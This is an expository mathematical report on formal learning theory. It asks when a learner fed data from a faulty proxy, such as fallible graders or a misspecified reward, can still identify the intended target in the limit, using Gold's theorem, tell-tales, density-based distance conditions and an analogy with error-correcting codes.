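# Learning the Intended Target in the Limit from a Faulty Proxy

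## Targets, proxies and learning in the limit

In machine learning, a designer often wants a system to learn one goal but can only supply data about a similar one. The intended goal is the *target*, and the similar one is the *proxy*. Formal learning theory, a branch of mathematics and philosophy that grew largely out of E. Mark Gold's *Language Identification in the Limit* (1967), can be used to study when a learner given endless proxy data can still eventually learn the target.

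Suppose a company trains a program to answer questions and pays graders to mark each answer right or wrong. The graders check short answers line by line and judge them correctly. Long answers tire them, so they sometimes pass a twelve-page derivation with a false step on page nine. They would pass the same derivation again, so marking it twice does not help. New answers arrive every day, some longer than any before, and the theory assumes they never stop arriving. The company wants the program to learn the standard "this answer is correct", but the data come from a different standard, "this answer gets past our graders".

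An answer is a finite string of characters, so one can list all possible answers, shorter ones first, and number them 0, 1, 2, …. The target is then a function f on the natural numbers, with f(n) = 1 if answer n is correct and f(n) = 0 if it is not. The proxy is a second such function g, with g(n) = 1 if the graders pass answer n. The *agreement set* is the set of all n where f(n) = g(n); in the example it contains every short answer and some of the long ones. The *hypothesis class* C is the set of all functions the designer accepts as possible targets, and the learner has to succeed whichever member of C is the target. A function with values 0 and 1 can also be treated as the set of numbers where its value is 1.

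Other kinds of goal fit the same notation. In reinforcement learning, a reward function assigns a number to each course of events. A record of a finite course of events is a string, and so is a reward written to finitely many decimal places, so the reward the designer has in mind and the one the designer manages to program both become functions from natural numbers to natural numbers. A written specification, such as a rulebook or a suite of tests, is a finite document, but if it is precise enough for someone to apply it to any case, it determines a verdict for every n. In that case, g is the infinite table of these verdicts.

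Even in the most favourable case, where f and g coincide and every item in the stream is correct, there are classes that no learner can learn, for reasons other than grader error.

### Gold's model

*Learning Indexed Families of Recursive Languages from Positive Data* (Lange, Zeugmann and Zilles, 2007), a survey of forty years of work following Gold, lists what a learning model has to specify: the admissible targets, the admissible learners, the data, the hypothesis space, and the criterion of success. In Gold's model, the target is a function f in C that is not revealed to the learner. The learner receives an endless sequence of pairs (n, f(n)), one at a time, in which every n eventually appears. After each pair, the learner, which is an algorithm, computes a hypothesis from the pairs received so far. The hypothesis is a program, or the number of a program in an agreed list. *Learning Recursive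 Functions* (Zeugmann and Zilles, 2007) uses the term *mind change* for a hypothesis that differs from the previous one.

In learning in the limit, the learner succeeds on a stream if it makes only finitely many mind changes and ends on a program for f. It learns f if it succeeds on every stream for f, and it learns C if it learns every function in C. Papazov and Flammarion (2025), in *Learning Algorithms in the Limit*, give a good reason to require success on every stream, even though data seldom arrive in the worst possible order. If the designer could pick the order, it might encode a program for f, and the learner could decode it without generalising.

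The definition doesn't require the learner to know when it has finished. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002) gives the example of an ornithologist who conjectures after the first black raven that all ravens are black, and keeps that conjecture until she sees a raven of another colour. She ends on the right answer whether or not all ravens are black. A raven of another colour would prove to her that they are not all black, but if every raven she meets is black, she is right from the first one on and can never be certain of it, because the next might differ.

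The same holds for functions. Consider the class of functions that are zero from some point on, and suppose a learner for this class announces that it has finished after seeing finitely many values of the constant function 0. Another function in the class has the same values so far but a 1 further out, and for that function the announcement is false. So only a learner that can always change its hypothesis can learn the class. Ambainis's *Probabilistic Inductive Inference* surveys a stricter model, called finite learning, in which a learner may output only one conjecture, which must be correct. Far fewer classes are learnable in this model.

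Learning in the limit also sets no deadline for convergence. If two candidates agree on a single case, a stream can repeat that case for the first million items, and no learner can tell the candidates apart until the repetition stops. Johnson (2004), in *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science*, uses an argument of this kind to show that almost no class is learnable if the learner must converge within a number of items fixed in advance. A positive result in Gold's model is therefore weak, while a negative result is strong because it holds even for a learner with unlimited time.

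Infinitely many programs compute the same function, so a learner could be right from some point on and still switch for ever among correct programs. Learning theorists count this as *behaviourally correct* learning, but Gold's stricter criterion requires the learner to settle eventually on one program. Lange and colleagues report that some algorithms can learn classes of sets in the behaviourally correct sense that no algorithm can learn in Gold's.

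### Identification by enumeration

A simple learner is enough for many classes. Suppose that C comes with a list f₀, f₁, f₂, … of total functions (functions with a value for every n), and that one program computes fᵢ(n) from i and n. At each stage, the learner outputs the first i for which fᵢ agrees with all the data so far.

To see why this works, let k be the first place in the list where the target f appears. Each earlier function differs from f on at least one number. Since there are only k of them, the stream will have included a number on which each is wrong after finitely many items. From then on the learner passes over all of them. It never passes over fₖ, because the data are correct, so it ends on fₖ after at most k mind changes. Every step is computable because the functions are total, so checking whether fᵢ agrees with finitely many pairs always terminates.

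For example, let fᵢ(x) be the binary digit of i in position x, counting from the right and starting at 0. The list then contains exactly the functions with values 0 and 1 that are zero from some point on. Let the target be 1 at the numbers 1 and 3 and 0 elsewhere, and let the data arrive in the natural order. The learner outputs 0 after (0, 0), changes to 2 after (1, 1), stays at 2 after (2, 0), and changes to 10, which is 1010 in binary, after (3, 1). No later item contradicts f₁₀.

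Gold thought identification by enumeration so natural that he conjectured that every learnable collection of functions can be learned this way. The conjecture, which the textbook chapter *Beyond Identification by Enumeration* sets out, is false. Zeugmann and Zilles discuss a counterexample, the class of self-describing functions. A function f is self-describing if f(0) is the number of a program that computes f. A learner can identify such a function by waiting for the pair (0, f(0)) and outputting f(0), but Zeugmann and Zilles prove that no computable list of total functions contains all self-describing functions.

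No such list contains the whole collection of total computable functions either. Given a list f₀, f₁, f₂, …, the function with value fₓ(x) + 1 at x is total and computable but differs from each function in the list. Gold proved, as Papazov and Flammarion recall, that no algorithm of any kind learns this collection from pairs of inputs and outputs.

The reason is that, for any given learner, we can construct a computable function that it fails to learn. The function stays at 0 until the learner's hypothesis gives 0 for the next number. This must happen at some stage, because a function that stayed at 0 forever would be one the learner has to learn. The function takes the value 1 at that next number, then returns to 0 until the hypothesis again gives 0 for the next number, where it takes the value 1 again, and so on. The function is computable because its values can be found by running the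 learner and its hypotheses, and infinitely many of those hypotheses are wrong.

The obstacle is that no program can list all the total computable functions. Such a list exists mathematically, because there are only countably many programs, and a learner that could consult it would succeed by enumeration. A designer can avoid this obstacle by narrowing the class. Papazov and Flammarion show, for instance, that the functions computable in polynomial time are learnable from inputs and outputs alone.

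### Text, informant and Gold's theorem

So far the learner has seen negative cases as well as positive ones. For sets, Gold distinguished two kinds of data. An *informant* labels every number as a member or a non-member of the target set. A *text* lists only members, in any order and with any repetitions, and eventually includes every member. The company in the example has an informant if it keeps every answer together with its verdict, but only a text if it throws the rejected answers away. Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) make the same distinction for language models in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*. They treat the large corpora on which developers first train the models as positive examples, and contrast these with later feedback in which experts also mark statements as wrong.

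With an informant, enumeration learns every class of sets for which a computable list of membership tests exists. It can fail with a text, because no item in the text ever contradicts a set that properly contains the target. If such a set comes before the target in the list, the learner never reaches the target.

Gold's theorem shows that no learner, however clever, can avoid this trap for the class made up of all finite sets of natural numbers together with the set ℕ of all natural numbers. Without ℕ, the class would be learnable, because the learner could output the set of items seen so far, which is correct and never changes once every member has appeared.

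Suppose some learner learns the class. If we feed it 0, 0, 0, …, which is a text for {0}, it must at some stage output a hypothesis for {0}. We then switch to 1, 1, 1, …. If we continued with 1s forever, the whole stream would be a text for {0, 1}, so at some later stage the learner must output a hypothesis for {0, 1}. We then switch to 2, and so on. The resulting stream eventually contains every number, so it is a text for ℕ. On this text the learner outputs in turn hypotheses for {0}, {0, 1}, {0, 1, 2} and so on without end. It never settles, so it does not learn ℕ, which contradicts the assumption.

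Johnson gives the proof in a more general form, for any class that contains an endless chain of ever larger sets together with their union, and uses it to correct several misreadings in cognitive science. The proof makes no assumption about how the learner works, though some critics had taken the theorem to concern an unbiased learner, or one with unlimited memory, that tries every possible grammar. It applies to learners that prefer small sets, to learners that treat the long absence of an item as evidence against it, and to learners that no computer could run. Learning is impossible because of how the candidate sets overlap, not because of the complexity of individual languages, as other critics had thought. A single set is always learnable, by the learner that outputs its description whatever the data, and an infinite class in which no two sets share a member is learnable too, since the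 first item identifies the target.

How much this matters in practice is open to dispute. The stream in the proof is tailored to the learner that it defeats, and Johnson compares the theorem's bearing on children to that of Gödel's incompleteness theorem on pocket calculators: the limit is real, and normal use may never come near it. Karbasi and colleagues are less relaxed. They prove that a detector which sees only correct statements can decide in the limit whether a language model produces false ones exactly when the underlying class is learnable from text, and they say that their results carry over to data that a random process generates. Both positions can be right about their own cases. A child has to arrive at something close to the language of its parents, whereas Gold's criterion demands exactly the right set. (Relax the task in another direction, so that the learner must only produce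 new members of the target without ever naming it, and it becomes possible for every countable collection of infinite sets.)

### Tell-tales

In 1980, Dana Angluin characterized the classes that are learnable from text. A *tell-tale* for a set L in a class is a finite subset D of L such that no set in the class both contains D and is a proper subset of L. Once all of D has appeared in the text, the learner can conjecture L without the risk that the true set is a proper subset of L. A class with a computable list of membership tests is learnable in the limit from text exactly when some program, given any set's number in the list, lists the members of a tell-tale for that set. The program need not signal when it has listed the last member.

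Lange and colleagues use an observation of Lenore and Manuel Blum to explain why a learnable class must have tell-tales. If a learner learns L, then some finite sequence of members of L brings it to a correct hypothesis that no further members of L will change. Otherwise, one could extend any finite sequence of members of L to force another change of hypothesis. Repeating this while adding the remaining members of L one by one would give a text for L on which the learner never settles. The set D of items in the stabilising sequence is a tell-tale for L. If the class contained a proper subset L′ of L that included D, one could present the sequence and continue with a text for L′. The learner would remain at L and so fail on L′.

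In the other direction, the learner outputs the first j for which Lⱼ contains all the data so far and the data include every member of Lⱼ's tell-tale that the program has listed so far. Suppose a wrong candidate comes before the target in the list. If it lacks some member of the target, that member eventually appears in the data and rules it out. If it properly contains the target, its tell-tale has a member outside the target. That member never appears in the data, so the learner rejects the candidate once the program has listed it. When the tell-tales exist but no program lists them, behaviourally correct learning is still possible, which explains the gap between the two kinds of convergence.

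The sets of multiples Lᵢ = {i, 2i, 3i, …}, for i ≥ 1, meet the condition. The single number i is a tell-tale for Lᵢ because if i lies in Lₖ and Lₖ lies inside Lᵢ, then k divides i and i divides k, so k = i. A learner can output the greatest common divisor of the numbers seen so far. Karbasi and colleagues mistakenly use this collection to illustrate their impossibility result. Their theorem and Angluin's together imply that detection succeeds for it. The mistake in the example does not affect their theorem.

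Gold's class fails the condition at ℕ. Any finite set D is itself in the class and is a proper subset of ℕ, so ℕ has no tell-tale. A second example, closer to the graders' situation, starts with the class of all sets that omit exactly one number. None of these sets contains another, so any non-empty finite subset serves as a tell-tale, and the learner succeeds by conjecturing that the smallest number not yet seen is the missing one. Adding ℕ to the class makes it unlearnable from positive examples, because for any finite D there is a number outside D, and the set that omits only that number contains D and is a proper subset of ℕ. So no learner can succeed from positive examples alone if it must allow both that every answer is acceptable and that exactly one is not. With an informant the problem is trivial, because the learner can conjecture ℕ until a negative label identifies the missing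 number.

Learners cannot always avoid guessing too large a set by guessing the smallest one that fits the data. Lange and colleagues describe a learnable class for which no such policy works. Any algorithm that learns the class must sometimes conjecture a proper superset of the target. Nothing in the text can contradict that conjecture, so the algorithm must withdraw it on other grounds.

### How large a set of cases is

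The usual measure of how often a proxy and its target differ is *asymptotic density*. Counting the cases is not enough, because the agreement set and its complement may both be infinite. The density of a set A of natural numbers is the limit, if it exists, of the share of the first n numbers that lie in A as n grows. For example, the multiples of 3 have density 1/3, and the powers of 2 have density 0 even though there are infinitely many of them.

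The share need not approach a limit. Let A consist of the blocks 1, 4 to 7, 16 to 31, and so on, where each block runs from 4ᵏ to 2·4ᵏ − 1. Among the first 2·4ᵏ numbers, A has 1 + 4 + … + 4ᵏ = (4ᵏ⁺¹ − 1)/3 members, a share that approaches 2/3 as k grows. A has no more members until 4ᵏ⁺¹, and by then the share has fallen to nearly 1/3. The share keeps rising and falling between these values, so it has no limit. The *upper density*, the limit superior of the shares, exists for every set, and for A it equals 2/3.

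Density depends on the order in which the cases are listed. If answers are listed by length, graders who are right on answers of up to a page and wrong on all longer ones have an agreement set of density 0, however many short answers they mark in practice, because only finitely many answers fit on a page. A proxy can also agree with the target on a set of density 1 and still err on infinitely many cases, and even agreement on infinitely many cases does not determine the target.

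### Three questions about the same stream

It is easy to run together three things that one might ask about a learner and its data.

One question is whether the data determine the target. A target is *identifiable* if no other candidate in the class is compatible with both the whole infinite stream and the assumptions made about its errors. (Many authors apply the word to classes on which some learner succeeds, but "learnable" is clearer for that.) Correct and complete data always make the target identifiable, because the stream lists every value of the function or every member of the set. Incomplete data can leave it unidentifiable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an example from Clark Glymour, who asked whether observations of normal and brain-damaged patients could reveal how the modules of the mind connect. No amount of evidence about stimulus and response can distinguish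 some of the possible architectures from one another. Jeffrey Bub later showed that the architecture can be recovered under restrictive assumptions about the connections, which in effect shrink the hypothesis class until the data suffice.

A learner can converge to every target in a class only if the data determine the target. If two candidates are compatible with the same stream, the learner produces the same hypotheses in both cases and must fail in one of them. This condition is necessary but not sufficient. In Gold's class every complete text determines its set, yet no learner succeeds. The data also determine the target among the total computable functions, yet no computable learner succeeds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a general test for learners without computational limits. A reliable learner for a countable list of rival hypotheses exists exactly when each hypothesis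 is a finite or countable disjunction of refutable claims, where a claim is refutable if, whenever it is false, some finite amount of data shows this. In Gold's class, the hypothesis "the target is ℕ" fails this test. The hypothesis "the target is F" passes for each finite set F, because it means that for some n all items lie in F and all members of F have appeared by stage n.

A learner can fail on a problem that another learner would solve. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with Nelson Goodman's riddle about emeralds. Either all emeralds are green, or for some number t the emeralds examined before t are green and all later ones are blue. One rule conjectures "all green" until a blue emerald appears, then conjectures the t that fits the data. This rule converges to the truth whichever hypothesis is correct. Another rule always conjectures that the next emerald will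 be the first blue one. Its conjectures always fit the data so far, but if all emeralds are green, it never conjectures the truth.

A rule that works in one problem may fail in another. Suppose that either all but finitely many swans are white or all but finitely many are black. No finite set of observations contradicts either claim, so a learner that keeps its hypothesis until an observation contradicts it may keep a false one for ever. A learner that switches whenever more than 70 per cent of the swans so far have the other colour converges to the true hypothesis, because there are only finitely many exceptions.

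## When a proxy fixes the target

Correct and complete data always fix the target, but data from a faulty proxy may not, even if the proxy is right infinitely often. Let the class contain only the functions "always 0" and "always 1", and let the proxy be g(n) = n mod 2, which gives 0 for even numbers and 1 for odd ones. The proxy is right on every even number if the target is "always 0", and on every odd number if the target is "always 1". The learner receives the same pairs for both targets, (0, 0), (1, 1), (2, 0), (3, 1) and so on, so it outputs the same hypotheses. Since these hypotheses cannot converge to both functions, the learner fails to learn at least one of them.

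*Language Generation with Infinite Contamination* (Mehrotra, Velegkas and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem for texts. If a text alternates between members of the target set and members of a disjoint set, nothing in it shows which of the two sets is the target. A single wrong item can be enough to cause this, as in another of the paper's examples, where the class contains the set of all positive integers except 1 and the set of all positive integers except 2. A text that lists every positive integer then has exactly one wrong item, whichever set is the target.

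A candidate is *compatible* with a proxy if the designer's assumptions about errors allow that proxy when the candidate is the target. If two candidates are compatible with the same proxy, no learner succeeds on both. So a target can be identifiable under one assumption about errors and not under another, even with the same data. The assumption in the parity example, that the proxy is right infinitely often, is too weak to exclude either function. Kelly (1988), in *Formal Learning Theory and the Philosophy of Science*, describes underdetermination in similar terms, asking which collections of theories one can reliably distinguish on a given sort of evidence and how background knowledge affects the answer. Here, the background knowledge is what the designer knows about the proxy's errors.

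### Knowing where the proxy is right

Suppose the company knows a set A of answers that its graders mark correctly, and knows nothing about their verdicts on other answers. The target is then identifiable exactly when no other candidate has the same value as the target on every answer in A. If another candidate does, the proxy's verdicts on A fit both, and its verdicts elsewhere can't distinguish them because those verdicts could be anything. If no other candidate does, the verdicts on A rule out every candidate but the target.

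Learning is no harder than with correct data if one program can decide which cases belong to A and another can list the candidates. The learner discards every pair outside A and applies identification by enumeration to the rest. This works because every wrong candidate differs from the target somewhere on A.

How large A must be depends on the class. If the candidates are polynomials with natural-number coefficients, any infinite A is enough, because two different polynomials agree on only finitely many numbers. Even the powers of 2, which have density 0, are enough. If the candidates are the functions that are zero from some point on, A must contain every number. If 7 were missing, for example, the function that is always 0 and the function that is 1 only at 7 would agree on A. If the graders are reliable only on answers of up to a page, A is finite. With m answers in A, there are only 2ᵐ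 possible patterns of verdicts, so the company can tell apart at most 2ᵐ candidates.

Here the company knows that the graders are right on A, but it doesn't know whether they are wrong elsewhere. If it knew that they were wrong on every other answer, it could reverse those verdicts and recover the whole target, since each answer has only two possible verdicts.

The company may be unable to identify the target if it knows only that some infinite agreement set exists. Suppose the proxy is n² on even numbers and n³ on odd ones. Both polynomials agree with it infinitely often, so either could be the target. The company could tell which if it knew where the proxy was right. *Language Generation and Identification From Partial Enumeration* (2025) treats a related problem in which the stream omits an unknown part of the target set. It gives a topological condition on the class that determines whether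 identification in the limit is possible. Removing finitely many strings from the set of all strings never changes whether it is possible, as long as we count sets that become equal as the same set. With a known agreement set, by contrast, removing a single case can make two candidates indistinguishable.

### A distance condition

A designer who does not know where the errors lie may still be able to limit how common they are. *Program Synthesis in the Presence of Infinite Number of Inaccuracies* (Jain, 1994) extended Gold's model to streams with infinitely many errors, and a section below covers the published hierarchies for such errors. The simpler condition given here, its learner and the proofs were worked out for this report.

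Here, the *distance* between two functions means the upper density of the set of numbers on which they differ. Hirschfeldt, Jockusch and colleagues (2015), in *Asymptotic Density and the Coarse Computability Bound*, use this measure for sets. They note that it is a pseudometric, which means that it has the usual properties of a distance except that two different sets can be at distance 0. For example, the set of even numbers is at distance 0 from the same set without the powers of 2. The usual properties include the triangle inequality: the distance from f to h is at most the distance from f to g plus the distance from g to h. This holds because wherever f and h differ, g must differ from at least one of them.

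Now suppose that the proxy g errs on a set of upper density at most e, and that any two candidates are at distance at least 2e + d, where d > 0. Then the target is the only candidate within distance e of g, so it is identifiable. To prove this, let f be the target and h any other candidate. Since f is at distance at least 2e + d from h and at most e from g, the triangle inequality implies that h is at distance at least (2e + d) − e = e + d from g, which is greater than e.

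A distance of exactly 2e between candidates is not enough to identify the target. Suppose the proxy accepts every number. For each i from 0 to k − 1, let one candidate accept every number except those that leave remainder i on division by k. Whichever candidate is the target, the proxy errs on a set of density 1/k. Any two candidates are at distance 2/k, exactly twice that density, and all k candidates are compatible with the proxy. Since k can be arbitrarily large, a low error rate does not by itself make the target identifiable.

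Mehrotra and colleagues give a similar example, in which k sets with no common member all fit one stream. Each of their sets contains the numbers with a given remainder when divided by k, and they state the error rate as 1/k. But each set contains only one in k of the numbers, so the error rate tends to 1 − 1/k. The figure 1/k is correct for the complements of these sets, which are the candidates used here.

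### A learner that keeps count of high errors

Uniqueness means that the data fix the target, but a learner still has to find it. Suppose that one program computes every candidate in a list f₀, f₁, f₂, …, as in identification by enumeration, and that the learner knows the rational numbers e and d. The learner works through the cases in the order 0, 1, 2, … and stores any pair that arrives early, so the order of the stream does not matter. After m cases, the *running error* of a candidate is the share of the numbers 0 to m − 1 on which it differs from the proxy.

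The learner sets a threshold at e + d/2. After each case, it adds one penalty point to every candidate whose running error is above the threshold. A candidate's score is its index plus its total penalty points, and the learner outputs the candidate with the lowest score, taking the smaller index in a tie. After m cases, f₀ has a score of at most m and each fᵢ has a score of at least i, so the learner can ignore every candidate with an index above m. Each step is therefore a finite computation.

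To see why the learner converges, let fₖ be the target. The limit superior of its running error is at most e, which is below the threshold, so its running error exceeds the threshold only finitely often. Its score therefore stops growing at some number S. A wrong candidate is at distance at least e + d from the proxy, so its running error exceeds the threshold infinitely often and its score grows without limit. Candidates with an index above S always have a score above S. That leaves the finitely many candidates with an index of at most S, and the scores of the wrong ones among them eventually pass S for good. From then on the learner outputs the target. (If the list contains the target more than once, the scores of all copies stop growing, and the learner settles on one copy.)

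With correct data, enumeration needs at most k mind changes to reach fₖ. No such bound holds with a faulty proxy, because the proxy can be wrong on the first million cases without changing the density of its errors, and the target is penalized on each of those cases.

The score adapts a device that Mehrotra and colleagues built for producing new members of the target set without naming the set. They rank each language by its index plus the stage from which its running error has stayed below a threshold. The penalties deal with a bad candidate whose running error rises above the threshold and falls below it infinitely often. For example, suppose the target is "always 0", the proxy wrongly accepts multiples of 10, and a rival candidate accepts the numbers from 2! to 3! − 1, from 4! to 5! − 1, and so on. Each block is so much longer than everything before it that the rival's running error climbs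 close to 0.9 by the end of each accepted block and falls back close to 0.1 before the next one. If the rival comes first in the list, a learner that outputs the first candidate whose running error is currently below 0.5 returns to the rival infinitely often. A learner that counts penalties eventually abandons the rival, because penalty points are never removed.

### Without a common margin

If any two candidates are at a distance greater than 2e but no single d works for all pairs, the proof of uniqueness still holds. However, convergence can fail for every learner, including the one above. For example, suppose e = 0, so that the proxy may err only on sets of density 0, and the class contains "always 0" and, for each i ≥ 1, the function "multiple of 2ⁱ". The distance between "always 0" and "multiple of 2ⁱ" is 1/2ⁱ, and any two of the other functions are also at a positive distance. Every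 target is therefore identifiable, but no learner, computable or not, learns the class.

Suppose that some learner did learn the class. Let the proxy give the verdicts of "multiple of 2" until the learner outputs that function, as it eventually must. Then let the proxy switch to the verdicts of "multiple of 4". If it never switched again, it would have erred on only finitely many cases with "multiple of 4" as the target, so the learner must later output "multiple of 4". The proxy then switches to "multiple of 8", and so on, keeping to "multiple of 2ⁱ" for at least 2ⁱ cases. The proxy accepts an ever smaller share of the numbers, and the running error of "always 0" tends to 0. So the proxy is compatible with "always 0", but the learner changes its hypothesis infinitely often and does not learn that function.

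The argument is that of Gold's theorem, with ever closer functions in place of ever larger sets. Gold's own form of it is enough to rule out learning all regular languages from text, a case that *Differentially Private Language Generation and Identification in the Limit* (2026) uses to show how restrictive identification is. (A regular language is a set of strings that a machine with a fixed, finite memory can recognise.)

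The learner can also do without a single d for the whole class if it can compute, for each fᵢ, a margin dᵢ greater than 0 such that every other candidate is at distance at least 2e + dᵢ from fᵢ. It then uses the threshold e + dᵢ/2 for fᵢ, and the proof of convergence works as before. In the class just described, "always 0" has no such margin, because other candidates come arbitrarily close to it.

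### Even numbers and multiples of 10

In a simple example, the target accepts the even numbers. The proxy does too, except that it wrongly rejects the multiples of 10, so its errors have density 0.1. The only rival is "multiple of 3".

The disagreements with the proxy repeat every thirty numbers. From 0 to 29, the proxy accepts twelve numbers and the rival accepts ten, with four in common (6, 12, 18 and 24). They disagree on fourteen numbers, eight that only the proxy accepts and six that only the rival accepts, so the rival's running error tends to 14/30, or about 0.47. The target's running error tends to 0.1.

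The target and the rival differ on half of all numbers, so with e = 0.1 the distance condition holds for d = 0.3, and the threshold is 0.25. Let the rival have index 0 and the target index 1, so that the wrong candidate comes first in the list. The learner then proceeds as follows.

| Cases seen | Running error of "multiple of 3" | Its score | Running error of "even" | Its score | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
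| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | "multiple of 3" |
| 2 | 1/2 | 2 | 1/2 | 3 | "multiple of 3" |
| 3 | 2/3 | 3 | 1/3 | 4 | "multiple of 3" |
| 4 | 3/4 | 4 | 1/4 | 4 | "multiple of 3" |
| 5 | 4/5 | 5 | 1/5 | 4 | "even" |

The target gets penalty points early on because 0 is a multiple of 10 and the proxy rejects it. After the third case, it gets no more. The rival gets one after every case, so the learner never returns to it. With only these two candidates, the proxy could err on any set of upper density below 1/4 and the target would remain identifiable.

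### The proxy as a candidate

The condition fails if the class also contains a third function, "even but not a multiple of 10". This function is the proxy itself, so its running error is always 0. Its distance from "even" is 0.1, but the condition requires 0.2 plus a margin. The stream is the same whether the target is "even" and the proxy errs on one case in ten, or the target is "even but not a multiple of 10" and the proxy never errs. Both possibilities respect the limit on errors, so no learner succeeds on both.

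The learner's choice now depends on where the new candidate appears in the list, although the evidence about the target is the same either way. If the new candidate has index 2, its score stays at 2, and the learner settles on it from the third case on. If it had index 9, with hopeless candidates filling the gap, the learner would settle on the target, "even", whose final score of 4 would be lower.

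A limit on how often the proxy errs allows it not to err at all, so any proxy that belongs to the class could itself be the target. If the target is a different function within distance e of the proxy, the class fails the distance condition and the target is not identifiable. The same ambiguity arises in reward learning when the programmed reward is one that the designer might have meant.

A designer who knows that the proxy errs can rule out the proxy itself as the target. If the company has found that its graders are wrong on at least one answer in twenty, for example, it can rule out "gets past our graders". In the numerical example, a lower limit of 0.05 on the density of errors excludes "even but not a multiple of 10" and makes "even" identifiable again. But it would not exclude "even but not a multiple of 20", if the class also contained it. This candidate accepts 10, 30, 50 and so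 on, which the proxy rejects, and agrees with the proxy everywhere else, so its running error tends to exactly 0.05. If the target is "even", this candidate corrects half of the proxy's errors and treats the other half as intended. A verdict on 20 that is known to come from the target would distinguish it from "even".

Large classes nearly always have this problem. *Algorithmic identification of probabilities is hard* (2014) gives the primitive recursive functions as an example of a class that a program can list and a learner can therefore identify from correct data. (Roughly, these are the functions a program can compute using only loops whose number of repetitions is fixed before each loop begins.) Changing a single value of a primitive recursive function gives another primitive recursive function. So if the proxy may be wrong on even one case, no target in this class is identifiable. The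 same is true, for the same reason, of the functions computable in polynomial time, which Papazov and Flammarion showed to be learnable from correct data.

One response is to require only that the learner match the target outside a set of density 0. The learner described above still settles on one such function if any two candidates are either at distance 0 or at distance at least 2e + d. The proof is the same, except that the scores of all candidates at distance 0 from the target stop growing. This handles isolated changes, but not a proxy that errs on one case in ten. For that, the learner could name several candidates at once. *Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit* (2026) describes work by Charikar and colleagues in which the learner outputs a short list and succeeds if the target is on it. In the three-candidate example, a list with "even" and "even but not a multiple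 of 10" would be enough, although the designer would still have to choose between them.

The other response is to keep the class small. That works only if the designer has reasons, independent of the data, to leave out functions close to the target, and the proxy in particular. A company might have such reasons, because "this proof is valid" has a short mathematical definition and "this proof gets past a tired grader" does not. A class of functions with short definitions could include the first and omit the second. But a class that is too narrow may also omit the target, and then neither of the two proofs above applies.

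### Comparison with error-correcting codes

The distance condition closely resembles one in the theory of error-correcting codes. A code is a set of strings of equal length, called codewords. A sender transmits a codeword, noise changes some of its symbols, and the receiver must work out which one was sent. The minimum distance of the code is the smallest number of positions in which two codewords differ. If noise changes at most t symbols and the minimum distance is at least 2t + 1, only the transmitted codeword lies within t changes of the received string. If two codewords differ in only 2t positions, noise can produce a string that is t changes from each, and the receiver can't tell which was sent.

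Repeating every bit three times gives a code with minimum distance 3, and a majority vote in each group of three corrects any single error. Adding a parity bit to four bits, so that the number of 1s is always even, gives minimum distance 2. A receiver who gets 10000 knows there was an error but cannot tell whether the sender transmitted 00000 or 10001.

The hypothesis class corresponds to an error-correcting code, the target to the transmitted codeword and the proxy to the received string. The learner's threshold of e + d/2 is half the guaranteed distance between candidates. Including the proxy in the hypothesis class corresponds to noise that turns one codeword into another, which the receiver cannot detect. An engineer prevents this by choosing codewords that are far apart, but a designer has to include all plausible goals, however close together they are.

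Receivers often choose the codeword nearest to the received string. For an infinite class, this rule can fail even when the distance condition holds. Let the target again be "always 0", with a proxy that wrongly accepts the multiples of 10. For each i, let another candidate agree with the proxy on all numbers n below 2ⁱ and output the binary digit of n in position i for all other n. Any two candidates in this class differ on half of all numbers, so the condition holds with e = 0.1 and d = 0.3. But at every stage some candidate matches all the verdicts so far and has a running error of 0, while the target's running error is positive because it disagrees with the proxy at 0. A learner that always picks the candidate with the lowest running error therefore keeps switching candidates forever. Adding each candidate's index to its score prevents this, because candidates far down the list start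 with a high score.

Hirschfeldt and colleagues use what amounts to an infinite repetition code in one of their proofs. They encode a set by giving every number in the block from n! to (n + 1)! − 1 the same value, 1 if n belongs to the set and 0 if it does not. Suppose a proxy for the encoded set has errors of upper density below 1/2. Then a majority vote in each block gives the right value for all but finitely many n. Each late block is so much longer than everything before it that a wrong majority there would push the fraction of errors so far close to 1/2 or above it, which can happen only finitely often.

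Codes also show that it matters where errors can fall. Richard Hamming's model, like the distance condition, allows errors anywhere as long as there are not too many. In Claude Shannon's model, noise flips each bit independently with a fixed probability. If a yes-or-no proxy erred in that way, with a probability below 1/2, any two candidates that differ on infinitely many cases could be told apart with probability 1. This would hold even if those cases had density 0, because most of the verdicts on them would favour the target. The graders' errors do not fit Shannon's model because they concentrate on long answers.

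Knowing where errors can occur helps in both theories. In coding theory, an erasure is a symbol that the receiver can see is missing. A code with minimum distance D can correct D − 1 erasures but at most (D − 1)/2 errors. If the designer knows which cases the proxy may get wrong, and those cases have upper density at most e, any distance greater than e between candidates is enough, because two candidates that agree on all the other cases are at distance at most e. When the designer does not know which cases these are, the guarantee needs a distance greater than 2e.

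## Wrong verdicts and missing verdicts

The distance condition limits how many cases a proxy gets wrong, whatever form the errors take. A proxy can err by giving a wrong verdict (an error of commission) or by giving no verdict (an error of omission). The two are easiest to compare when errors are scarce, so suppose for now that there are only finitely many errors, or that each false item eventually stops recurring.

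### Noisy, incomplete and imperfect data

In *Learning in the Presence of Inaccurate Information*, Fulk and Jain (1989) studied Gold's model with faulty data. A stream is *noisy* if it contains every correct item and some false ones. It is *incomplete* if everything in it is correct but some correct items never appear. It is *imperfect* if it may have both faults. A bound k limits the number of distinct false or missing items, and for imperfect data it limits their total. A false item counts once however often it occurs. It may recur for ever, so a learner can't recognise it by its rarity. The learner must still converge to exactly the right target.

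For a set presented by text, errors of commission make the stream noisy and errors of omission make it incomplete. For a function f, the items are pairs, and a noisy stream contains the correct pair (n, f(n)) for every n and also a false pair (n, y) for some n. The company would get such a stream if two graders marked every answer and at least one of them was always right.

A proxy that is itself a function cannot produce a stream like this, because it gives only one verdict on each case. If g(n) differs from f(n), the stream contains the false pair (n, g(n)) and never contains the true pair (n, f(n)). Each wrong verdict is therefore both an intrusion and an omission, which makes the data imperfect. The company is in this position if its graders pass the same faulty derivation every time they see it, and results about noisy data then do not automatically apply.

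### When a few errors do no harm

If the only candidates are the set of even numbers and the set of odd numbers, a learner can cope with any finite number of errors of any kind. It counts the distinct even and odd numbers in the text so far and outputs the set with the higher count. It must count distinct numbers because a single false number could occur more often than all the others together.

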